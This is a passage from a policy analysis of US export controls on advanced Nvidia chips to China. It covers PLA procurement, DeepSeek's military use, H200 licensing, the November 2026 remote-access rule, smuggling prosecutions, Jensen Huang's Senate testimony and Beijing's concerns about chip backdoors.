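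Patents are better evidence of use than tenders, because an inventor who describes training a model on an A100 has probably had access to one. In October 2025 Reuters published a review of two years of filings by NUDT and the "Seven Sons of National Defence", seven universities with a history of defence research. Reuters found 35 applications that mentioned A100s and 15 that mentioned Huawei's Ascend chips. In June 2025 the PLA's Rocket Force University of Engineering filed for a patent on a system for detecting targets in remote-sensing images, and said it had trained the system's model on A100s. Reuters could not tell whether the institutions had acquired their chips before the ban.

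C4ADS, a Washington group that investigates illicit networks, reviewed Chinese contracts and found more recent purchases (C4ADS (2026)). Universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026. Most of the buyers had ties to the government and the defence industry. Sellers bundled the chips into much larger orders, so the true number is probably higher. But the known purchases are small compared with the smuggling trade as a whole. The Straits Times' *Restricted Nvidia chips found at firms in China linked to Alice Huang* (2026) describes nearly 400 servers with restricted chips at companies in three parts of China.

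### Military-civil fusion and the buyer's promise

American officials distrust civilian buyers largely because of military-civil fusion, a Chinese policy of drawing civilian companies and universities into developing military technology. Xi called for this in a speech to PLA delegates in March 2013, and the government made it a national strategy two years later. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* explains that Beijing hopes closer contact with the civilian sector will help the PLA match and eventually surpass the American military.

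The policy has had some success. Army Recognition's *How civilian tech is powering China's army to rival the US* reports CSET's finding that suppliers outside the traditional defence industry won 764 of the PLA's AI-related contracts. State conglomerates still took most of the money.

Universities show why a civilian buyer's promise is hard to check. About 24 per cent of the employed graduates of Beihang University, one of the Seven Sons, worked for defence contractors in 2019, according to The Wire China's *Nvidia's China Partners and the PLA*. A Beihang graduate who now teaches in the United States compared Beihang to American universities, where Lockheed Martin and Raytheon recruit and some researchers do classified work. Tyler Jost, a specialist in Chinese politics at Brown University, replies that the Communist Party has more control over universities than any American government has.

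A Beihang laboratory could truthfully say it is buying a server for research on image recognition, then use it a year later to analyse pictures from military drones. Northwestern Polytechnical University, another of the Seven Sons, asked for servers to process data collected by drones, which could serve a crop survey or a weapons project. Most of the records The Wire China reviewed list no intended use, and some conceal the buyer's name.

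Resellers stand between the manufacturer and the user. Since 2022, at least 23 of the more than 120 Chinese companies that Nvidia lists as partners have won bids to supply blacklisted institutions or others with military ties. Winning these bids does not prove that the companies supplied Nvidia's chips. One of them, Shandong Yiran, said that none of its military deals included Nvidia products, and Nvidia says that any company can join its partner network without receiving products from it. Chinese companies can also lawfully sell some of Nvidia's weaker products to blacklisted universities.

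Renting chip time is even harder to detect. WireScreen found that the PLA's logistics force had awarded Paratera, a commercial computing provider, a 20-million-yuan contract for hours of chip time. An inspector at such a provider's data centre could find every chip at its declared address and held by its declared civilian owner, even while the chips were running a job for the PLA.

Fusion is a reason for suspicion because it explains how a Chinese company's chips, such as a carmaker's, might come to serve the PLA. We would need other evidence to conclude that any particular company's chips do.

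### DeepSeek and Alibaba

The evidence that the PLA wants civilian models is strongest for DeepSeek. Reuters saw a dozen PLA tenders from 2025 that indicated use of DeepSeek's models, and only one that mentioned Alibaba's Qwen. McFaul and Bresnick describe a request from August 2025 for a DeepSeek system that could translate, extract information, draft documents, and analyse flight paths and images. Another called for DeepSeek in a system commanding groups of unmanned vehicles. A unit in Anhui province sought a training ground for cyber operations that would connect to DeepSeek and offer "intelligent attack". A further tender was for using the model in propaganda and "psychological attack". The Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* reports that several defence companies have won contracts to develop AI tools for the armed forces.

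The US State Department told Reuters that DeepSeek had willingly helped China's armed forces and intelligence services and would probably keep doing so. DeepSeek did not respond to Reuters' questions about military use. The tenders cannot establish that DeepSeek willingly helped, because it publishes its weights and a PLA contractor can download them without asking. They do support the narrower claim that DeepSeek trained models on American chips and the PLA then sought to use those models.

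American engineers may also have contributed. Nellis (2026), in *Nvidia helped DeepSeek hone AI models later used by China's military*, reports on a letter from John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the US House committee on China, who cited Nvidia's own documents and wrote that the company had given DeepSeek extensive technical assistance. Helping DeepSeek use Nvidia's chips efficiently does not imply that the company expected the PLA to adopt the resulting models.

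Alibaba's position is less clear. Domino Theory's *Nvidia's H200 Is Headed to Chinese Military Firms* reports that in November 2025 the Pentagon moved to add Alibaba to its list of companies that it considers to be working with the Chinese military. Alibaba denies that it is a military company. The public tenders that ask for Qwen, Alibaba's model, are weak evidence either way, because a military unit can download Qwen without dealing with Alibaba.

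Tencent, which owns the messaging app WeChat, was already on the list. The list does not itself prohibit exports, and James reports that Beijing approved the first H200 deliveries in August 2026, to Tencent and ByteDance. The Commerce Department had thus licensed sales to a company that the Pentagon associates with the PLA.

### The companies cleared to buy the H200

Some less familiar buyers have raised more suspicion. In November 2026 The New York Times reported that the Commerce Department had approved New Matrix, a 17-month-old company, to assemble H200s into servers. According to Times of AI's summary, *NYT* (2026), the company's listed address in Beijing was an empty office, and the business park's managers had no record of the company. Two of its main owners appear in the records of companies connected to Wise Road, a private equity firm that Washington blacklisted in 2024. Two analysts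 told the newspaper that New Matrix might be a front for firms linked to Wise Road.

Another approved company, Maginfra, also had an apparently unused office. The local government of Jinan owns the company, and analysts link it to Inspur, a server maker that the United States blacklisted in 2023 for supporting China's military modernisation. The New York Times also found ownership ties between Chinese military suppliers and two other licensed companies, Zhejiang Yindun Cloud Technology and Shanghai Jiatang.

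The reporters found the links in Chinese corporate records that a licensing officer could also have consulted, which suggests weak screening, though none of this shows that an H200 has reached the PLA. Liza Tobin, a former China director at the National Security Council, doubted that either the Commerce Department or Nvidia was doing enough to ensure that buyers followed the licence terms, according to Tom's Hardware's *Two Chinese companies cleared to buy banned Nvidia AI chips*. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, had reportedly pushed staff to approve H200 exports, sometimes over other agencies' objections (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official*). BIS says it reviews every application carefully for security risks, and points to $324 million in penalties for export violations in 2025 and more than 90 enforcement officers hired in 2026.

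Better screening would catch companies like New Matrix but would be less effective against a large, genuine business that passed chips to the military. In May, Quartz (2026) reported a limit of 75,000 chips for each approved buyer. A company with that many could supply the sixteen that the PLA laboratory wanted by giving up about one in every 4,700.

### How much difference the chips would make

Public evidence is thinnest on whether American chips change what the PLA can do in a war. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University said in May 2025 that their DeepSeek-based system had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a task that would take human planners 48 hours. Reuters could not verify the claim, and the reported speed does not show whether the assessments were accurate.

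Zhu Qichao, a senior colonel who leads a research centre at NUDT, told Reuters in 2024 that American restrictions had affected its AI research "to some degree", but that his colleagues were determined to narrow the gap. His statement about the restrictions is useful evidence because a Chinese officer has little reason to exaggerate the success of American policy, though it concerns only research.

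The harm from a chip sale depends on what the PLA would have used instead. If Chinese developers had fewer chips and released their next model a year later, a unit translating documents could keep using the previous one with little loss, or download an American open-weight model. A unit that attacks computer networks would probably suffer more from the delay, because defenders would be using newer models to find and repair the weaknesses it was looking for. Bresnick describes export controls as a delaying tactic that gives the Pentagon time, and expects Chinese organisations to keep adapting.

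### Nvidia's reply

Nvidia denies that its chips matter to the PLA. When Senator Elizabeth Warren invited Huang to testify in June 2026, she wrote that AI chips exported to China "are also being used for military purposes", according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang won't testify before the Senate on Nvidia's China chip sales*. Huang has argued that the PLA "simply can't rely" on American chips because of the security risk, and that China does not need them to build its military. Nvidia's spokespeople say China has enough domestic chips for every military use, "with millions to spare". They also say that a few dozen second-hand processors make no difference, and that restricted products would be useless for military work without Nvidia's support, software and maintenance.

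The argument about reliance is persuasive for weapons, because a military would be foolish to put a chip in a missile if a hostile government might disable the chip or withhold a replacement. Many PLA tenders require domestic technology. Sunny Cheung of the Jamestown Foundation found that in 2025 the PLA made more use of contractors that claimed to rely only on Chinese hardware, though Reuters could not confirm this.

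American chips are less risky in a laboratory than in combat, because a laboratory can disconnect its server from the internet and would lose only research time if the chips failed. This may be why military researchers kept asking for Nvidia chips while their superiors called for self-reliance. WireScreen also found units that sought Nvidia chips inside servers from approved Chinese brands, so a server that looks domestic may still contain American processors.

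Nvidia is probably right that export controls cannot leave the PLA without chips. Huawei shipped 572,000 chips in the first half of 2026, and the PLA's known requests are tiny in comparison. But Huawei cannot meet its orders, so China does not have millions of good chips to spare. "A few dozen" also looks too low for what the PLA has sought, given the hundreds of records and the 474-node cluster.

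Nvidia's reply mostly concerns chips that the PLA buys for itself. It does not address the argument about DeepSeek, whose models the PLA can use without owning any American chips.

### Beijing's charge, and its own ban on military users

The Chinese government accuses Washington of using security as a pretext. Liu Chang, a spokesperson for the Chinese embassy in Washington, told The Wire China that the United States had unfairly blacklisted Chinese companies and that China opposed the US government's "overstretching the concept of national security".

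This complaint has some merit. If any civilian company in China might help the PLA, American officials can find a military reason to refuse any sale, including sales of chips that would only be used to recommend videos. Chinese companies cannot easily defend themselves, because no document proves that a company will never share a model or rent out a server. Defenders of the controls can answer that most of the chips' civilian benefits also go to companies whose models the PLA can adopt, but they would then be conceding that the controls reach far beyond military buyers.

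Beijing makes the same distinction between civilian and military customers in its own export controls, and faces the same difficulty. Its notice of December 2024 curbed exports of gallium and other materials, and also banned exports of all dual-use items (goods with both civilian and military applications) to American military users or for military purposes. When China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) suspended the curbs on materials, it left this ban in force, Global Times reports.

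An American importer can therefore buy Chinese gallium for phone chargers but not for military radar. MOFCOM has to trust the importer's account of where the metal goes, much as BIS has to trust a Chinese cloud company's account of who uses its chips. But in February 2026, MOFCOM placed 20 Japanese entities on a watch list because it could not verify the end users and end uses of dual-use exports. One of them was the carmaker Subaru, which also builds helicopters for Japan's armed forces.

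## How Washington tries to control who buys and rents American chips

A Chinese company can get computing power from American chips without smuggling them. It can import the chips, have a subsidiary buy them in another country, or rent time on chips that somebody else owns. BIS made importing easier in January 2026, confirmed in May that subsidiaries abroad need licences, and restricted renting in November.

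### Selling the H200 to China

Under its January rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reviews a sale to China case by case only if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 is well below both limits. AMD's MI325X, the other chip that BIS gave as an example, has a TPP of about 20,900, so the agency seems to have set the TPP limit just above it. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips have a TPP well over 30,000, and BIS still presumes that it will refuse to let them into China.

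The rule also lets an exporter send China and Macau at most half as many units of a chip as it has shipped to American customers for use in the United States. If those customers had received a million H200s, Chinese buyers could buy up to 500,000. The allowance will hardly grow once American companies stop buying the H200, which Nvidia has already replaced with better chips. The exporter must also certify that its Chinese sales will not delay American orders or take up factory capacity that American customers need.

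The independent laboratory that checks each shipment picks its own sample of chips and measures their TPP, their memory and the speed of their connections to other chips, to confirm that they are no more powerful than the licence allows. It must do the tests in the United States and have no financial interest in the sale. The easier policy covers only exports from the United States, and BIS still presumes that it will refuse shipments to China from anywhere else, so an H200 made in Taiwan has to go through the United States to reach a Chinese buyer.

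Nobody tests the buyer in the same way. The Chinese company receiving the chips has to check who its own customers are, secure the building and keep unauthorised people from using the chips remotely. The exporter's list of remote users in China, Russia and elsewhere must also cover users whose parent companies are based there. US agencies can learn something about Chinese companies' customers from the list, but those companies supply the information. BIS says it will routinely confirm what applicants certify by whatever methods it thinks appropriate. It expected the rule to bring in only about 100 more applications a year, few enough for officials to examine each one closely, but the empty offices of New Matrix suggest that they have not always done so.

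### Chinese-owned companies in other countries

Since November 2023, BIS has required a licence to send advanced AI chips to any company with its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. The requirement applies wherever the chips are going, so that a company like Alibaba cannot get around the limit on exports to China by buying them through an office in Singapore.

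In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) moved the text of its licence requirement for Chinese-owned companies abroad into the AI Diffusion Rule. That May it announced that it would not enforce the rule, so exporters could reasonably wonder whether the older requirement had lapsed too. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued on 31 May, confirmed that the requirement still applied. BIS added that genuine data-centre operators who otherwise followed the rules did not have to stop using or servicing chips because of the guidance.

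It is hard to tell how many chips companies shipped that year believing they needed no licence. The legal uncertainty also makes violations harder to prosecute, because a seller can argue that it honestly misread the law.

### Why renting was legal

The May guidance applied to a Chinese company that bought chips in Malaysia, but not to one that rented them from a Malaysian owner. In its client alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, the law firm Wiley traces this gap to an opinion that BIS issued in January 2009 and reaffirmed in 2014. BIS concluded that providing computing capacity over a network was not an export, because the customer received neither the machine nor any controlled software or technology.

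That was a sensible reading of a law about shipping goods, and in 2009 it probably did little harm. But a developer training a model needs to receive only the finished weights, so chips in Johor, Malaysia, are almost as useful to it as chips in China.

### The rule of 19 November 2026

BIS announced a rule on remote access in mid-November. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed BIS to release it. ("Super intelligence" is now the US government's official term for AI.) Agencies rarely announce that others wrote their regulations, and BIS did so while members of Congress were questioning how it had handled chip sales.

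BIS controlled the hardware rather than declaring that renting is an export. Anyone who sends advanced AI chips to a data centre abroad now needs a licence if they know that the data centre will provide a "significant" amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or parent companies in China or the other embargoed countries. Under American export law, "knowing" includes being aware that something is highly probable, so a seller cannot avoid the rule by deliberately not asking. BIS will consider applications case by case and has not banned such rentals outright.

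"Significant" means a total TPP of more than 12 million, or about 760 H200s. It takes fewer of the more powerful Blackwell chips to reach that total:

12,000,000 ÷ 40,000 = 300 Blackwell chips

The figure of 40,000 is for the Blackwell processors in Nvidia's GB200 servers. Nvidia puts 72 of these in a rack, a cabinet about the size of a large refrigerator. Four racks hold 288 chips, just under the limit, and a fifth would exceed it.

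This is small for a data centre, but it still allows useful work. On 760 H200s, DeepSeek's 2.79 million chip-hours of training for V3 would take:

2,790,000 ÷ 760 ÷ 24 = about 153 days

A Chinese company could therefore train a model like DeepSeek's V3, released in December 2024, in five months without anyone needing a licence for the chips. Today's leading models take far more computing power, so training each one below the threshold would take years, and the developer would fall behind. This means the threshold restricts the training of leading models much more than ordinary ones.

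Morrison Foerster explains that BIS adds up the chips in "linked data centres", meaning sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a single whole. An operator therefore couldn't stay under the limit by dividing 3,000 H200s among four linked buildings. A customer could still rent 700 H200s in each of several unconnected data centres. This would work poorly for training one large model, because the chips have to exchange results constantly, but well for running a finished model, because each site can answer different users' questions. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports that SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research company, predicts Chinese developers may train their models at home and run them abroad.

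The rule also applies to chips that have already left the United States. If a data centre in Thailand bought its chips for Thai customers and later rents more than the threshold to a Chinese company, the change of use requires a licence, even if the current owner had no part in the original export. The rule still applies if the chips are inside a foreign-made server. American export law disregards small amounts of American content in some other foreign products, but BIS does not allow that here.

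Commercial recommender systems, the programs that choose which videos or products to show people, are exempt. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) explains in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) that they do not pose the same threat to national security. The exemption partly answers Beijing's complaint that Washington sees a military purpose in everything. It also creates a new verification problem, because a cluster that recommends videos during the day can train a language model at night. The data-centre operator may be able to tell the difference from how the chips communicate, but BIS cannot.

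### Five countries and a deadline in February

The rule also requires exporters to get a separate licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, even if no Chinese company is involved. BIS sees an unacceptable risk that buyers in these countries will pass the chips on to China. American-owned companies are exempt as long as the exporter reports the shipments. A data centre that Microsoft builds in Malaysia can therefore receive chips without this licence, while one built by a Malaysian company cannot. The Commerce Secretary can add more countries after consulting other officials.

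BIS also threatened to restrict exports to the United States from countries whose governments tolerate evasion, impose new licence requirements on those countries and lower their status in the American control system. The agency has few officers abroad and would like local authorities to do much of the checking.

Data centres that were already renting more than the threshold to Chinese companies have 90 days to obtain a licence, which AIAIAI.FYI calculates as 17 February 2027. After that, those without a licence must stop or "face future export restrictions". The penalty applies to future exports because BIS cannot switch off chips that are already in another country. It can, however, block further shipments to the operator, which would soon lose customers to data-centre companies that can still buy new chips.

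Another part of the rule concerns Chinese companies that design their own AI chips and have them made abroad. BIS already required chipmakers such as TSMC to presume that an advanced processor from an unapproved designer was a controlled AI chip unless somebody showed otherwise. The November rule gives some designers fewer ways to overcome that presumption, depending on where they or their parent companies are. Without this restriction, a Chinese designer could set up a company in a third country and order chips that it could not order from Shanghai.

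The table sets out how the main routes now stand.

| Route | Position in December 2026 | What BIS relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Importing an H200 into China | Licence, case by case | Laboratory test; buyer's checks on its users |
| Importing a Blackwell chip into China | Licence, normally refused | Exporters, customs and investigators |
| Chinese-owned company buying abroad | Licence, normally refused | Seller's knowledge of who owns the buyer |
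| Renting abroad, above 12 million TPP | Licence, case by case | Seller's and operator's knowledge of the customer |
| Renting abroad, below 12 million TPP | No licence under the remote-access rule | Operator's count of the chips rented |
| Renting chips inside the United States | Outside the remote-access rule | – |

The last row follows from the decision to control shipments rather than access. When Nvidia sells chips to a company in California, nothing leaves the country. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), a SemiAnalysis article, points out that Chinese companies can lawfully build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. American officials could at least inspect such a data centre or obtain a court order against its owner, which they cannot easily do in Johor. But Washington now restricts a Chinese developer's use of 1,000 Blackwell chips more tightly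 in Malaysia than in California.

In November, CBS News reported in *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* that at least two California companies with Chinese owners were buying the chips. The investigation concerned potential access, and Chinese ownership does not prove that anyone in China has used the chips or that the companies have broken any law.

### The server case and Megaspeed

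The strongest public evidence of large-scale smuggling is a criminal case. In March 2026 the Justice Department charged three men tied to Super Micro, an American company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips, with smuggling billions of dollars' worth of AI servers into China. One of them co-founded the company, according to Reuters' *US lawmakers ask whether Nvidia CEO's smuggling remarks misled regulators* (2026). The charges are not convictions, but they are better evidence than a broker's boast or an anonymous tip because prosecutors have to be ready to prove them in court.

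The sums are also much larger than in most of the other cases. An eight-chip server with Nvidia's recent processors costs very roughly $400,000. At that price, every billion dollars buys 2,500 servers, or 20,000 chips. C4ADS's search of Chinese contracts turned up 56 chips, and the servers that The Straits Times described would hold a few thousand. If the prosecutors are right, a single scheme moved many times more chips than researchers had found in purchase records, so counts of documented chips are a poor guide to the total.

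Megaspeed, the Singaporean company that rented out Nvidia's chips, is a less certain case. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026) describes the investigation. Commerce opened it in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity, and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. The following month, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and American agents inspected the company's premises with Singaporean police. The Justice Department then took over the criminal part of the investigation.

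On 23 November 2026 BIS blacklisted Megaspeed and six other companies. The legal basis, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026), is a "significant risk" that the companies are or may become involved in diverting chips. BIS does not have to prove diversion to blacklist a company, and it did not claim to have proved it. Bot Mutiny found no report of criminal charges against Megaspeed, which says the allegations in the press lack verifiable evidence. Another of the seven, Apex Enterprise Solutions, is a Singaporean subsidiary of Alibaba, which denies that Apex ever diverted restricted chips and has promised to challenge the decision.

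Washington blacklisted Megaspeed 17 months after Nvidia had stopped selling to it. Even with the manufacturer's records and help from the local police, Washington needed more than two years from opening its inquiry to bar every supplier from dealing with one company. AI chips become outdated in a few years, so a buyer that delays investigators for that long may have already got most of the use it wanted from its chips.

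### Huang's testimony to the Senate

In 2025, while Nvidia was seeking licences to sell to China, Huang told reporters there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". He said a Grace Blackwell system weighs nearly two tons and would not fit in a backpack. By March 2026, Senators Elizabeth Warren and Jim Banks had asked the Commerce Department to investigate whether such remarks had misled the officials who granted the licences.

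Mollman and Feldman (2026), in *Jensen Huang hearing*, report that Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that he now believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia's chips into China. He thought this happened after Nvidia had sold the chips to computer manufacturers, who build them into systems for data centres and cloud companies. Huang has a commercial interest in denying smuggling, so his admission carries more weight than the same statement from a supporter of tighter controls.

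In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) said he believed that Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought would divert them, and that he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips. On the day of the hearing, a Justice Department official told Newsweek that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Nvidia. These statements concern what the company believed and what prosecutors can show, so they could both be true even if people further down the supply chain smuggled many chips.

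Tim Scott, the Republican chairman, opened the hearing by citing reports that Chinese developers were using American chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, according to Hendrix (2026), *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*. Andy Kim, a Democrat, asked how Nvidia oversees companies that rent out its chips, including to customers who may have links to the Chinese military. Huang replied that the people renting the chips were "not my customers", and that knowing the end users was a real problem.

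Nvidia may sell chips to a server maker, which sells to a data-centre owner, which leases the building's capacity to a cloud company, which rents chips to a developer. Each company knows the next one, but perhaps none knows them all. The November rule is meant to address this by holding every company in the chain responsible for what it knows. That encourages companies to ask more questions, but a customer can still give false answers.

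Even so, Nvidia could have asked more than it did. It has now appointed a chief compliance officer and a vice president of global intelligence. It has also introduced Fleet Intelligence, a technology that Huang says will help detect smuggling by identifying and locating chips. He told the senators that some customers and countries might not accept the technology.

### How many chips have reached China?

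SemiAnalysis claims that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China. If each chip needs about 2 kilowatts, including its share of the server and the cooling, 1.5 gigawatts would power around 750,000 chips. That is more than the number of Nvidia chips IDC counted in China in the first half of 2026, though IDC's total may include some of the same ones.

Nanos and colleagues rely partly on private sources, but anyone can check one of their methods, which compares what Taiwan reports sending to China with what China reports receiving from Taiwan. For servers, the Chinese figure is 75 times the Taiwanese one.

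The article itself gives an innocent explanation for much of this ratio. Taiwan records the country it ships goods to, while China records the country where they were made. If a server goes from Taipei to a warehouse in Malaysia and then to Shenzhen, Taiwan records an export to Malaysia and China records an import from Taiwan. This would widen the gap even if the server were an ordinary web server that anyone may sell to China, and the customs category includes many of those. The size of the mismatch therefore shows that a lot of Taiwanese servers reach China through other countries, but not whether they contain restricted chips.

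Prices are more informative. The Indonesian and Malaysian shipments averaged $350,000 to $450,000 per unit, far too much for an ordinary server and about right for one with eight advanced AI chips. The average rose sharply in 2026 and is higher than the average for servers going to the United States, where companies are buying AI servers in enormous numbers.

High prices might have other causes. Customs officers may count a whole rack of ordinary servers as one unit, and the memory shortage has made every server more expensive. Licensed H200s are a less likely explanation, because the January rule requires them to come from the United States and the first ones arrived only in August. None of these seems enough to explain the whole rise, so the trade data probably reflect a large flow of restricted chips.

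They do not support the full estimate by themselves. Nanos and colleagues find at least $11 billion of suspicious trade in 2026, which allows a rough comparison:

$11 billion ÷ $400,000 = 27,500 servers

27,500 × 8 chips × 2 kilowatts = 0.44 gigawatts

This is less than a third of 1.5 gigawatts. The rest would have to come from earlier years or from routes that these statistics miss. SemiAnalysis thinks the largest source is chips re-exported from the United States, but it keeps most of the details for paying subscribers. The company sells data on the chip supply chain and has good access to the industry, but it also benefits from striking headlines. An estimate in the hundreds of thousands of chips is reasonable given the evidence, with a wide margin of error.

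Black-market prices also give some idea of how well the controls work. In *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, Downing (2026) reported in early November that the price of a smuggled rack of B300s had surged to $2.8 million. Since these racks have a market price, smugglers can evidently still deliver them. But buyers would not pay that much if chips were easy to get, so the controls are making restricted chips scarcer and more expensive for Chinese companies without keeping them out.

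### What companies and third countries object to

Nvidia began limiting its partners before BIS did. Downing reports that it told cloud companies to keep at least 51 per cent of their business non-Chinese. After the rule came out, Nvidia warned customers that serving Chinese clients could expose them to legal action (Morales, 2026, *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule*). Nanos and colleagues cite Korean press reports that Nvidia also told manufacturers to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries. Some data-centre owners with Chinese tenants are reportedly trying to sell their chips, and banks have put loans for such projects on hold. According to AIAIAI.FYI, SemiAnalysis has counted $12.58 billion of cloud business that customers delayed or cancelled after the rule.

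Much of this caution goes further than the rule requires. A bank does not know whether BIS will approve a licence, so it treats the whole project as risky, including the part that serves Malaysian hospitals. Supporters of the controls may welcome that caution, since it reduces Chinese access at no cost to the government. Companies that invested when renting to Chinese customers was lawful bear the cost.

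The law firm Morrison Foerster calls BIS's assertions in the rule about the legal status of existing data centres with Chinese customers "significant but contestable". If BIS means that some of these data centres already broke the law, their operators could face penalties for doing what the opinions of 2009 and 2014 seemed to permit. The firm also expects companies to question the threshold and the method of adding up linked sites. The rule is already in force, but BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027.

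Governments in Southeast Asia have to weigh their data-centre industries against their access to American technology. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said that "we do not want Singapore to be used and abused as a conduit" for evading American controls. Malaysia went further, announcing a day after BIS blacklisted the seven companies that it would advise every data centre in the country not to host or serve them (Faisal, 2026, *Malaysia Tells Data Centres to Shun Seven US-Blacklisted Firms*).

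The five countries' cooperation helps BIS, but they are cooperating under threat of trade penalties and may stop if they conclude that they are bearing the burden of someone else's dispute. American partners and allies had already protested against the AI Diffusion Rule. The new requirement is narrower, but it treats the five countries' companies as less trustworthy than American ones operating in the same places. Huang has argued that the world's AI should run on American technology, but a Malaysian investor who has seen the terms change within a week has some reason to ask what Huawei can offer. Huawei, however, cannot currently fill its Chinese orders.

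### Bills in Congress and the suspended affiliates rule

BIS can loosen regulations as quickly as it tightens them, and has done both within a single year. Members of Congress who distrust the administration's policy therefore want to put controls into law by attaching export bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes.

The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS clear authority over remote use of controlled technology. The November rule had to regulate remote use through controls on the hardware because BIS had long held that renting was not an export. A company could still challenge that rule in court by arguing that it stretches existing law. The bill would remove most of that legal doubt and would also let BIS regulate rentals that involve no shipment, possibly including those in California.

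The AI Overwatch Act would let Congress review proposed sales of advanced AI chips to China and block them, much as it can with arms sales. Public debate over the H200 would then take place before the chips shipped, rather than in hearings afterwards. The act would also make export policy harder to use in negotiations with Beijing, because Trump could no longer guarantee a sale that Congress might block. The MATCH Act would press allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to adopt American limits on selling chipmaking machines to China. The Chip Security Act would require checks on where chips are.

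The affiliates rule, which would automatically blacklist any company at least half owned by blacklisted firms, is still suspended. The suspension was originally due to end on 9 November 2026, but the two governments have extended their truce, so the rule should stay suspended until at least January.

Speedmatrix, a Malaysian company on the November blacklist, is a wholly owned subsidiary of Megaspeed, according to Faisal. Under the affiliates rule, which BIS gave up, listing Megaspeed alone would have covered Speedmatrix. Without the rule, BIS has to find and name each subsidiary, and the owners of a listed company can register another one in days. Huang told the senators that Nvidia was still investigating companies linked to Megaspeed, some of which it had learned about from recent press reports.

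The rule would also have burdened honest sellers, who would have had to work out who owned every customer, often from incomplete Chinese records. Beijing's threat of retaliation suggests it expected the rule to affect many more companies than those on the blacklists.

### Beijing's threat of countermeasures

On 17 November, the day after BIS filed the remote-access rule, MOFCOM threatened countermeasures. Its options include reinstating its broad rare-earth controls and its metals ban, both of which it has only suspended. So far it has done less than it has threatened, and a week after this threat it extended the suspension of the metals ban.

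The timing gives both governments something to bargain with. The truce and the suspension of the metals ban both run out in January, and Chinese companies could lose much of their rented computing power after 17 February. Washington could grant licences to data centres with Chinese customers in exchange for rare earths, as it gave up its restriction on chip-design software in July 2025. That would give Beijing further reason to think the controls are negotiable, and American officials would find it harder to persuade Malaysia or Singapore that the controls are a matter of national security.

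## Why Beijing suspects American chips

In July 2025, Washington let Nvidia resume sales of its H20 chip to China. About two weeks later, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) summoned the company to question it about the chip's safety. Beijing had long objected to American limits on which chips China could buy, but a Chinese regulator was now raising doubts about one that Washington allowed.

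### The summons of 31 July 2025

The CAC told Nvidia to explain the security risks from "vulnerabilities and backdoors" in the H20s it sold in China, and to submit supporting documents. It cited American lawmakers' calls for exported chips to have "tracking and location" features, according to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025). It also said that American AI experts, whom it did not name, had revealed that Nvidia's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely was already mature.

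It did not claim to have found a backdoor either. It inferred the risk from what American politicians wanted and what American engineers could apparently build.

American politicians had indeed proposed tracking AI chips. In May 2025 Senator Tom Cotton introduced a bill to require location checks on AI chips under export controls, as DW's *网信办约谈后 英伟达：芯片没有“后门”漏洞* reports. Trivium China's *CAC targets Nvidia's H20 chip over "backdoor" concerns* (2025) connects the summons to another proposal, from Representative Bill Foster, a former physicist. Foster told Reuters that much of the tracking technology was already built into Nvidia's chips. He also wanted to stop unlicensed chips from starting up, which a Chinese owner could fairly call a kill switch. A week before the summons, the White House's AI Action Plan recommended exploring "new and existing location verification features" to keep chips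 out of "countries of concern". A Chinese official could easily read "existing" as an admission that American chips already had such features.

None of these proposals was law. If H20s had already contained a tracker that Washington could use, Congress would have had less need to require one. The proposals are only weak evidence against a hidden tracker, though, because most members of Congress would not know about a secret intelligence programme.

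A summons is not a penalty under Chinese law, and the maximum fine for failing to fix such a fault is only 500,000 yuan (about $70,000). Nvidia had more to fear from a formal cybersecurity review. The CAC opened one into Micron, an American maker of memory chips, in March 2023 and failed the company less than two months later. Operators of critical infrastructure had to stop buying Micron's products, some removed chips they had already installed, and other Chinese companies became wary of dealing with it. The CAC never published details of the fault it found.

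On 21 July the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, had already warned on its WeChat account that foreign manufacturers might build backdoors into chips, devices or software, through which they could switch on cameras and microphones or collect data remotely. The ministry suggested that people in key confidential posts use Chinese chips and operating systems.

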